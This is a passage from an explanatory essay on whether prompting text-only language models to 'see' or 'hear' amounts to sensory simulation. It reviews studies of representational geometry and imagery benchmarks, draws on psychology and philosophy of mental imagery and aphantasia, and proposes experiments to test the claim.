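Qwen3 is also the family in which Wang and colleagues found their main effect. These two studies don't establish that a model can shift toward an image encoder and still be very bad at imagery, although that may well be true. McCarty and Morales ran Qwen3 through a hosting service and don't state its size. It could have as many as 235 billion parameters, while the largest model that Wang and colleagues tested has 32 billion. Every item in McCarty and Morales's task also tells the model to imagine something, so there is no condition without a cue to compare with.

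The findings would not conflict much even if the models were the same. Neighbour overlap is a coarse measure, while the letter task depends on exact shapes and positions. A model could place every caption about umbrellas near the others and still fail to identify a D on its side as looking like an umbrella.

### Puzzles and visual plans

Newer tests make it harder to treat success on a visual task as evidence of visual processing. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images on five kinds of puzzle, each with up to five steps. In one, the model must free a red car from a crowded car park by moving the vehicles in its way. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance across the puzzles.

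Letting the models draw the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. Errors in the drawings built up from step to step, and on most of the puzzles the models made poor use even of correct drawings supplied by the researchers. But when Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture of the car park with a list of positions, sizes and directions, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people. With those numbers, they could calculate the answer. A text-only model could in principle do the same, whether or not its hidden states resembled those of an image encoder.

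*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to imagining seeing, as a SEE cue instructs. Each of 14 models received 400 picture briefs and wrote a description of a single image for each one. A judging model compared the descriptions in pairs for usefulness, novelty and expressiveness (how well a description supports a concrete image). The ranking largely held when the researchers turned a subset of the descriptions into pictures and people judged the pictures without seeing the text.

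Luo and colleagues call all 14 models text-only because the test used them only with text, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also take images. DeepSeek R1, which learned from text alone, scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the average for expressiveness, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well below average. A model therefore doesn't need to learn from images to describe a scene concretely enough to draw, and general capability probably matters more. The test scores written plans, which Luo and colleagues say they don't treat as evidence of mental imagery.

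### Linking the shift to the answer

None of these studies measured both the geometry and the answers for the same items. Wang and colleagues found the shift on one set of captions and the gain in accuracy on another, with a different prompt. Both averages could rise even if the cue changed the geometry for some captions and helped the model answer questions about others, in which case the shift would not explain the better answers.

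A better test would measure the shift for each caption and check whether it predicts the change in the answers. MME would do as a starting point, because DINOv2 can process its 1,167 pictures. Neighbour overlap is too coarse for single items, since with *k* = 10 it can take only 11 values. Instead, let *sᵢ* be the rank correlation between caption *i*'s similarities to all the other captions and picture *i*'s similarities to all the other pictures. The shift for that caption is

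*Δᵢ* = *sᵢ*(SEE) − *sᵢ*(no cue)

If the shift improves answers, *Δᵢ* should be larger for answers that changed from wrong to right than for those that changed from right to wrong. With the invented counts used earlier (155 and 100 answers, respectively), the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller difference would require more questions.

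The experimenter can't take the hidden states from the model's reasoning about the question. A reply that names Avercamp could move the caption's representation closer to those of other paintings and also supply the answer, so the shift would correlate with correct answers even if it didn't cause them. Instead, the model could write the same fixed sentence under both prompts, as in *Did I See It or Think It?*, and the experimenter could take the hidden states from that sentence. The model would then answer the question without reasoning first.

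Even a clear correlation could have another cause, such as some captions being easier to understand. The experimenter would also need to change the hidden states directly, by adding the shift when the prompt has no cue and removing it when the prompt has one. If the shift improves answers, adding it should raise accuracy and removing it should lower accuracy.

Removing part of a hidden state can damage a model in general, so the test also needs tasks that shouldn't depend on sight. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), a study of reasoning, uses word recall for this purpose. The model reads a list of nouns and then picks which of two words was on it. The same study disregards one model's result on a task where it scored 54% before any damage, because chance was 50%. The celebrity questions in MME have the same problem. Accuracy on them was 50% without a cue and 52% with one, so they could hardly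 reveal any harm.

The experiment should also include questions about sounds, such as "Would this scene be louder than that one?" for captions of recordings. If the shifts are useful in the way the cues suggest, SEE should improve answers about appearance more than HEAR does, and answers about sounds less.

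## When a change in representation counts as simulation

Even if a SEE cue made a text-only model better at answering questions about appearance, the model might not be simulating sight. People use the word "simulation" for at least four things, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another. A model could:

- predict text as if the writer had seen or heard the scene
- re-use the machinery of perception when no stimulus is present
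- hold the scene in a picture-like format
- have an experience of seeing or hearing it

### Predicting as if someone had seen it

Wang and colleagues explain a cue's effect through what they call latent evidence. Someone who writes "a dog barks behind a fence" may have seen the dog, only heard it, or read about it, and will probably continue differently in each case. A model that predicts text well should allow for all three possibilities. The cue makes one of them more likely, although the model never receives a picture or a sound.

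They put the idea in words, but we can write it as a sum over the kinds of evidence *e* that the writer might have had:

*P*(*y* | *c*, *p*) = Σₑ *P*(*y* | *c*, *e*) · *P*(*e* | *c*, *p*)

Here *c* is the caption, *p* is the prompt, and *y* is what the model writes next. The first factor is the probability that someone with evidence *e* would write *y*. The second factor is the weight the model gives to that kind of evidence. The cue changes only these weights.

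Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer mentions the dog's colour with probability 0.30 after seeing the dog, 0.02 after only hearing it and 0.05 after reading about it. The probabilities of mentioning how loud the bark was are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05 in the same three cases.

| Prompt | Weight on "saw it" | Weight on "heard it" | Weight on "read about it" | Probability of mentioning colour | Probability of mentioning loudness |
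|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| SEE | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| HEAR | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

A model that works like this simulates a witness's report. It can learn what witnesses write from their writing alone, without anything resembling sight. This is the least demanding meaning of simulation, and most findings on sensory cues fit it.

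They fit partly because the sum is flexible. If *e* stood for types of document instead, such as field guides, recipes and radio scripts, the same formula would describe a cue that points to one part of the training text. One of Wang and colleagues' controls is also evidence against the simplest version. "They imagined seeing" should hint at the kind of evidence too, yet it led to much lower agreement than the command did. So the weights must depend on what the user asks for, and not only on what a writer might have perceived.

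The account predicts that a cue should matter less when the caption already reveals how the writer knew what happened, and this would be easy to check. In the example, SEE raises the odds of "saw" against "heard" from 2.5 to 18, a factor of 7.2. For "a muffled thud through the wall", those odds might start at 2 to 98, and the same factor would raise the weight on "saw" only to about 13%. If SEE shifted the representations of such captions as much as any others, the model would probably be following an instruction rather than inferring what evidence the writer had.

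### Re-using the machinery of perception

Psychologists usually mean something more demanding by "simulation". In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) proposed that people think with the same neural systems they use to perceive. In his account, when someone looks at a chair, attention selects part of the brain activity, such as the part that represents the chair's shape, and the brain stores a record of it. Thinking about chairs later partly reactivates the same visual areas. Barsalou defines these records by neural activity, not by conscious images, so people could simulate a chair without being aware of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* defines imagery similarly, as perceptual representation that sensory input doesn't directly trigger.

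On Barsalou's definition, a text-only model can't simulate sight because it has no visual system to reactivate. When it writes, it does reuse the layers that process the text it reads. But reading is the closest thing it has to a sense, so it could at most simulate reading.

Text-only models create a difficulty for part of Barsalou's theory. He contrasts perceptual symbols with amodal ones, which belong to a system separate from the senses, and he counts word representations learned from linguistic context as amodal. He argues that amodal symbols are arbitrary, so the symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than those for blue and red, whereas perceptual symbols should resemble each other roughly as the perceptions do. The colour circles in language models show this kind of resemblance, although no perceptual system produced them. Finding perceptual structure in a representation,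 or strengthening it with a cue, is therefore not a sign that the system re-uses perception.

### Holding the scene in a picture-like format

A picture and a sentence can both represent a red apple on a green table, but in different formats. Many parts of the picture represent part of the scene, while very few parts of the sentence do. In the 1980s, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images have a picture-like format, and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they are more like sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* introduces the debate with questions such as whether a pine tree or a frozen pea is a darker green. Most people seem to answer by comparing two images, but a stored list of shades would give the same answer, so behaviour alone couldn't settle the debate.

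Brain scans later gave Kosslyn's side its best evidence. The early visual areas are laid out like the retina, and when people visualise a triangle, a roughly triangular pattern of activity appears there. Introspection had been a poor guide, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers with vivid imagery tended to favour the picture theory and those with weak imagery the sentence theory.

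A computer could in principle use a picture-like format. *Imagery, Mental* explains that Kosslyn defined scanning and zooming as operations a digital computer could perform, so his theory needs no inner viewer to look at the image. But neighbour overlap can't detect such a format, because it reduces each scene to one list of numbers and compares whole scenes, whereas a picture-like format concerns the parts of a single scene. To look for one, we could give a model a description of a dog to the left of a tree, move the dog in the description, and check whether the represented distance between the dog and the tree changes accordingly.

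The colour circle meets a looser standard used by some philosophers, who call a format picture-like when it represents magnitudes by magnitudes. In the circle, the distance between two hidden states roughly follows the difference between the corresponding colours. If text-only models use those distances, they already have a slightly picture-like format for colour, without any cue.

### Having an experience

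Simulation can also mean an experience, as when people close their eyes and seem to see an apple. We can't determine from the geometry of a model's representations whether it has such experiences. DINOv2's representations match themselves perfectly, and hardly anyone concludes from this that DINOv2 experiences the photographs it processes, so a partial match with DINOv2 can't show that a text-only model experiences anything. A match with people wouldn't show it either. Xie and Alanwar recall Wittgenstein's thought experiment in which everyone has a box that only they can look into and calls whatever is inside a beetle. People can use the word in conversation whatever the boxes contain. Similarly, two systems could agree on every similarity among colours while only one of them experienced colour. This is no evidence that text-only models lack experience. To decide either way, we would need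 a theory of which processes produce experience, and researchers don't agree on one.

### From a shift in geometry to simulation

The argument that a cued model simulates seeing or hearing has four premises:

1. The cue moves the model's geometry toward the encoder's.
2. The encoder's geometry reflects sensory structure.
3. By moving closer, the model gains sensory content and not just information about categories.
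4. The model uses this content.

The measurements support the claim that the model's representations shift, at least for replies of 128 tokens. The shift probably comes mostly from the words of the reply, so the cue needn't put the model into any special state. But the model writes the reply from its own knowledge, so we can still credit the shift to the model, just as we credit people with what they work out by talking or sketching.

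The geometry of the image encoder that Wang and colleagues use probably reflects sensory structure mixed with category structure, which a model could also learn from words. They take the encoder to reflect "true sensory structure" because it learned from images. That doesn't quite follow, because training on matching crops of a photograph teaches an encoder to ignore much of what differs between them and keep what they share, which is often the kind of object or scene. In support of their view, the cues also worked with BEATs, which probably represents finer detail, and human vision discards a lot of detail too.

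Because of this mixture, the inference from closer geometry to sensory content is the weakest step in the argument. Neighbour overlap is a coarse measure, since a caption can move closer to the right pictures just by moving into the right category. An experiment described in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) suggests that much of what the two kinds of model share is category information. Pavlick and her colleagues used a simple linear map to turn an image encoder's output into input for a text-only model, which then wrote a caption. When the encoder had learned without any words, the captions captured only the general idea. One called a tennis racket a baseball bat, which has a quite different outline but is also sports equipment that people swing at a ball. A more complex map might have passed on more about shape.

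### Whether relations are all there is to meaning

A defender of the argument can reply that if meaning lies in relations, as Wang and colleagues assume, there is no further sensory content to gain. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use it in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

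Pavlick defends the view without claiming that it is correct, and explains what it would imply for grounding. If a mapping between the representations of a text-only model and those of a model with sensory input preserved every concept and relation, any computation on one set could in principle run on the other with the same result. The difference between the two sets would then hardly matter.

She compares such a model to someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north and which way is east, and can then work out south and west. The person needs both examples because the relations among the four compass points stay the same under eight rearrangements (four rotations, each with or without a mirror reflection), so north can't be identified from the relations alone. Learning which way is north leaves two possible arrangements, and also learning which way is east leaves one.

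Patel and Pavlick tested whether language models could do something similar with colours and directions. They showed the models examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, then asked about colours far from those shades, such as navy. The largest models did significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly. This is good evidence that the relations between colours in a text-only model are accurate enough to be connected to real colours with some examples.

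This reply doesn't support the argument about sensory cues, though, because it requires a mapping that preserves all the relations, and text-only models and image encoders disagree about most of an item's nearest neighbours. Also, if meaning depends on all of a word's relations, the meaning of "omelette" includes its links to eggs, breakfast and France. Pavlick considers it a strength of language models that their representations of colour words reflect more than perception. A SEE cue that weakened a word's non-visual links would make the model's representations more visual without improving its grasp of what the words mean.

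Pavlick also describes a defence that doesn't depend on relations. Her readers can refer to her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, without having met her or seen a photograph, because they learned the name from someone who knew her. A model that learns the word "red" from people who have seen red might inherit its meaning in the same way. According to Xie and Alanwar, *The Vector Grounding Problem* likewise argues that language models can meet the conditions for referring to things without a body. Even if these arguments succeed, they don't support the claim that a model simulates seeing or hearing, because readers can refer to Jean Pavlick without any idea what she looked like.

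### Using the content

A model might contain sensory content that has no effect on what it does. Pavlick describes the kind of experiment that can rule this out. Researchers edited a model's stored knowledge so that it treated Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and its predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. Wang and colleagues didn't edit the shift that a SEE cue produces, and the small gain on questions about pictures may come from recall. In Murphy and Brostow's elephant experiment, a direction from a text-only model did change what another model reported seeing, but the experiment didn't use sensory cues, so it can't show that the cues work through such directions.

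If further experiments confirmed all four premises, the model would simulate in the sense of predicting what a witness would write, since this requires little more than the premises state. The premises wouldn't establish two other senses of simulation, re-using perceptual machinery and having a picture-like format, because they are about which information the model has and uses, not how it stores and processes that information. Similarly, a shop assistant can answer questions about colours by looking up hue and lightness values in a paint catalogue, without simulating seeing the colours.

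### A sunset described by a blind novelist

A novelist blind from birth could learn from other writers that the light at sunset turns from gold to red and shines on the clouds from below, and write a convincing description of it. She would be simulating in the least demanding sense, because she writes what a sighted witness might write. She almost certainly doesn't re-create the look of red, but her knowledge of colours would also count as simulating sight if arranging scenes as sighted people do were enough.

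Shape and space are less clear. The visual cortex of most blind people is mostly intact and can process information from other senses. For example, people who find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes use early visual areas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as visual imagery triggered by sound. The novelist might therefore use visual areas to imagine the horizon and the layout of the beach, while her knowledge of the colours comes from language. A text-only model also learned about colours from language, but it has nothing like her visual cortex and has had no bodily sensations, such as the warmth of the sun.

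### People who solve imagery tasks without images

People with aphantasia report no conscious mental images when they try to visualise something. McCarty and Morales cite estimates that they make up 1–4% of the population. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they are at least as accurate as other people on mental rotation tasks, although they take longer. This suggests that the tasks don't require conscious images. In McCarty and Morales's study of imagined letters, people's ratings of how vivid their imagery was didn't predict their scores (correlation −0.17, *p* = 0.09).

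People with aphantasia may have unconscious images, which Barsalou's theory allows, or they may solve the tasks in another way. Many say they use verbal strategies. Physical measures suggest that at least some of them process things differently. *Missing images* reports that when they imagine something, their pupils contract less than other people's and the imagined thing has less influence on what they perceive next. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes studies in which they reacted less strongly to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures, and in which sentences about hand movements produced no sign of motor simulation. Yet they report no difficulty understanding language. For hearing, *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence* found no clear evidence that they differ from typical imagers on auditory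 tasks.

Given these findings, a correct answer on an imagery task is only weak evidence that a person or model used a picture-like format. McCarty and Morales suggest that the best language models solve their task with "propositional" imagery, which uses sentence-like representations. They also consider whether imagining where things are is a separate ability from imagining what they look like. Brain imaging supports this distinction. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* cites an analysis of 46 experiments in which the two kinds of imagery engaged different visual pathways. Text can specify positions and rotations exactly, so a text-only model might learn to handle spatial imagery well while knowing much less about how surfaces look.

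### A model that reads someone else's description

Suppose a text-only model reads someone else's paragraph about a harbour at dusk, with no cue to imagine anything. Its hidden states will probably agree better with an image encoder's than they would for a short caption, much as OLMo3's did when it read Qwen3's replies. If this shift in geometry were enough for simulation, the model would simulate the harbour just by reading about it.

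That isn't absurd, because in Barsalou's theory people do the same when they read. But an average of GloVe's lists of numbers for the words in the paragraph might well also agree better with the image encoder, and computing it only requires looking up and adding numbers. Anyone who counts the language model's shift as simulation must then count the average too, or say what the language model does that the average doesn't. A plausible answer is that the language model tracks the scene, such as which boat is in front, and updates it when that boat leaves. A measure that compares whole captions doesn't test whether it does so.

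### How psychologists test for simulation in people

The most direct evidence comes from decoders trained on brain scans of people looking at things, then applied to scans of people imagining them. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* reports that this works in several studies, so imagery and perception must share some patterns of brain activity. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are mainly in the early visual areas or in higher ones, and the answer may depend on how much fine detail a task requires. Barsalou also cites findings that damage to the visual system impairs people's thinking about categories they know mainly by sight, such as birds.

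Response times also provide evidence. People take longest to judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the hand is upside down, according to *Degraded Visibility Body-Specifically Affects Mental Rotation*. We would expect this if they mentally turn something like an image through the angles in between. Barsalou argues that theories without perceptual symbols can explain such results only after the fact.

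Psychologists also look for interference, because two tasks that use the same mental processes should disrupt each other. Xie and Alanwar describe the example of Russian, which has separate words for two kinds of blue. Russian speakers tell these blues apart faster, but they lose this advantage when they do a verbal task at the same time. This suggests that the advantage depends on language.

The best-known test of this kind for simulation has failed to replicate. In the action–sentence task, people move a hand toward or away from the body to indicate that a sentence makes sense. If understanding "Art handed you the pen" involves simulating a movement toward the body, people should be slower to respond by moving the hand away. The first experiments found effects of 155 and 170 milliseconds, about 9% of the response time. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence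 compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a version of the task repeated in 18 labs, with 1,278 people after exclusions. No lab found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* replies that the average hides a group of positive results and a group of negative ones in almost every lab, and that the procedure was complex. The split may deserve a follow-up, but it would support the theory only if researchers could predict who will show which effect. *Sentence-based mental simulations* adds that even a real effect might come from the last words people hear, such as "to you", rather than from simulating the whole event.

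Tests with pictures have done better. In these tests, someone reads a sentence that implies an object's shape, such as one about an egg in a frying pan, then sees a picture and says whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. Zwaan and Pecher (2012), in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, found that people responded faster when the picture matched the implied shape, orientation or colour. The effect was larger for shape than for orientation. The original colour studies had found slower responses for matching colours.

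In earlier versions of the task, whether the picture matched was a clue to the right answer. *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* (van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removed this clue and still found strong evidence of a colour effect. But *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) found no compelling evidence of an orientation effect in nearly 4,000 people. The evidence is therefore fairly good for shape and colour but poor for orientation. Even the shape and colour effects might come partly from associations between words, because people often read about fried eggs and frying pans together.

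### Which of these tests a text-only model could take

| Evidence in people | Counterpart in a text-only model |
|---|---|
| A decoder trained on perception also works on imagery | None, because the model has no perceptual states to train the decoder on |
| Judgments take longer when an object is turned further | Partial: each forward pass uses the same number of layers, but written reasoning could get longer |
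| A second task that needs the same machinery interferes | Possible, using unrelated text about sights or sounds as the second task |
| Damage to visual areas impairs knowledge of visible things | Possible, by removing directions shared with an image encoder |
| A sentence speeds up responses to a matching picture | Only with words in place of the picture |

The last test would reveal little, because a language model that has read about an egg in a pan will assign "fried" a higher probability than "boiled" just from having learned which words occur together. Longer reasoning about larger rotations would also be ambiguous evidence, since a model might turn a letter in steps of 90 degrees and write a sentence about each.

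Tests that use interference or damage are more promising. An experimenter could ask a model how a scene looks or sounds while it copies a passage about colours or noises. If the passage about colours reduced accuracy more on questions about appearance, and the passage about noises reduced it more on questions about sound, the model would probably have separate resources for the two kinds of information. Removing the directions that the model shares with an image encoder should likewise reduce accuracy more on questions about appearance than on questions about sound. Both results would show that the model has parts specialised for sensory information. But those parts would have developed through training on text, so they wouldn't be perceptual systems in Barsalou's sense.

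A test of re-use like the one with brain scans requires a model that also takes images. An experimenter could train a decoder on the model's hidden states while it processes photographs of dogs, boats and omelettes, then apply the decoder to its hidden states when it is told to imagine one of them while copying a neutral sentence. If the decoder identified the imagined object more accurately under SEE than under HEAR, that would suggest that the model was re-using representations it had formed for images.
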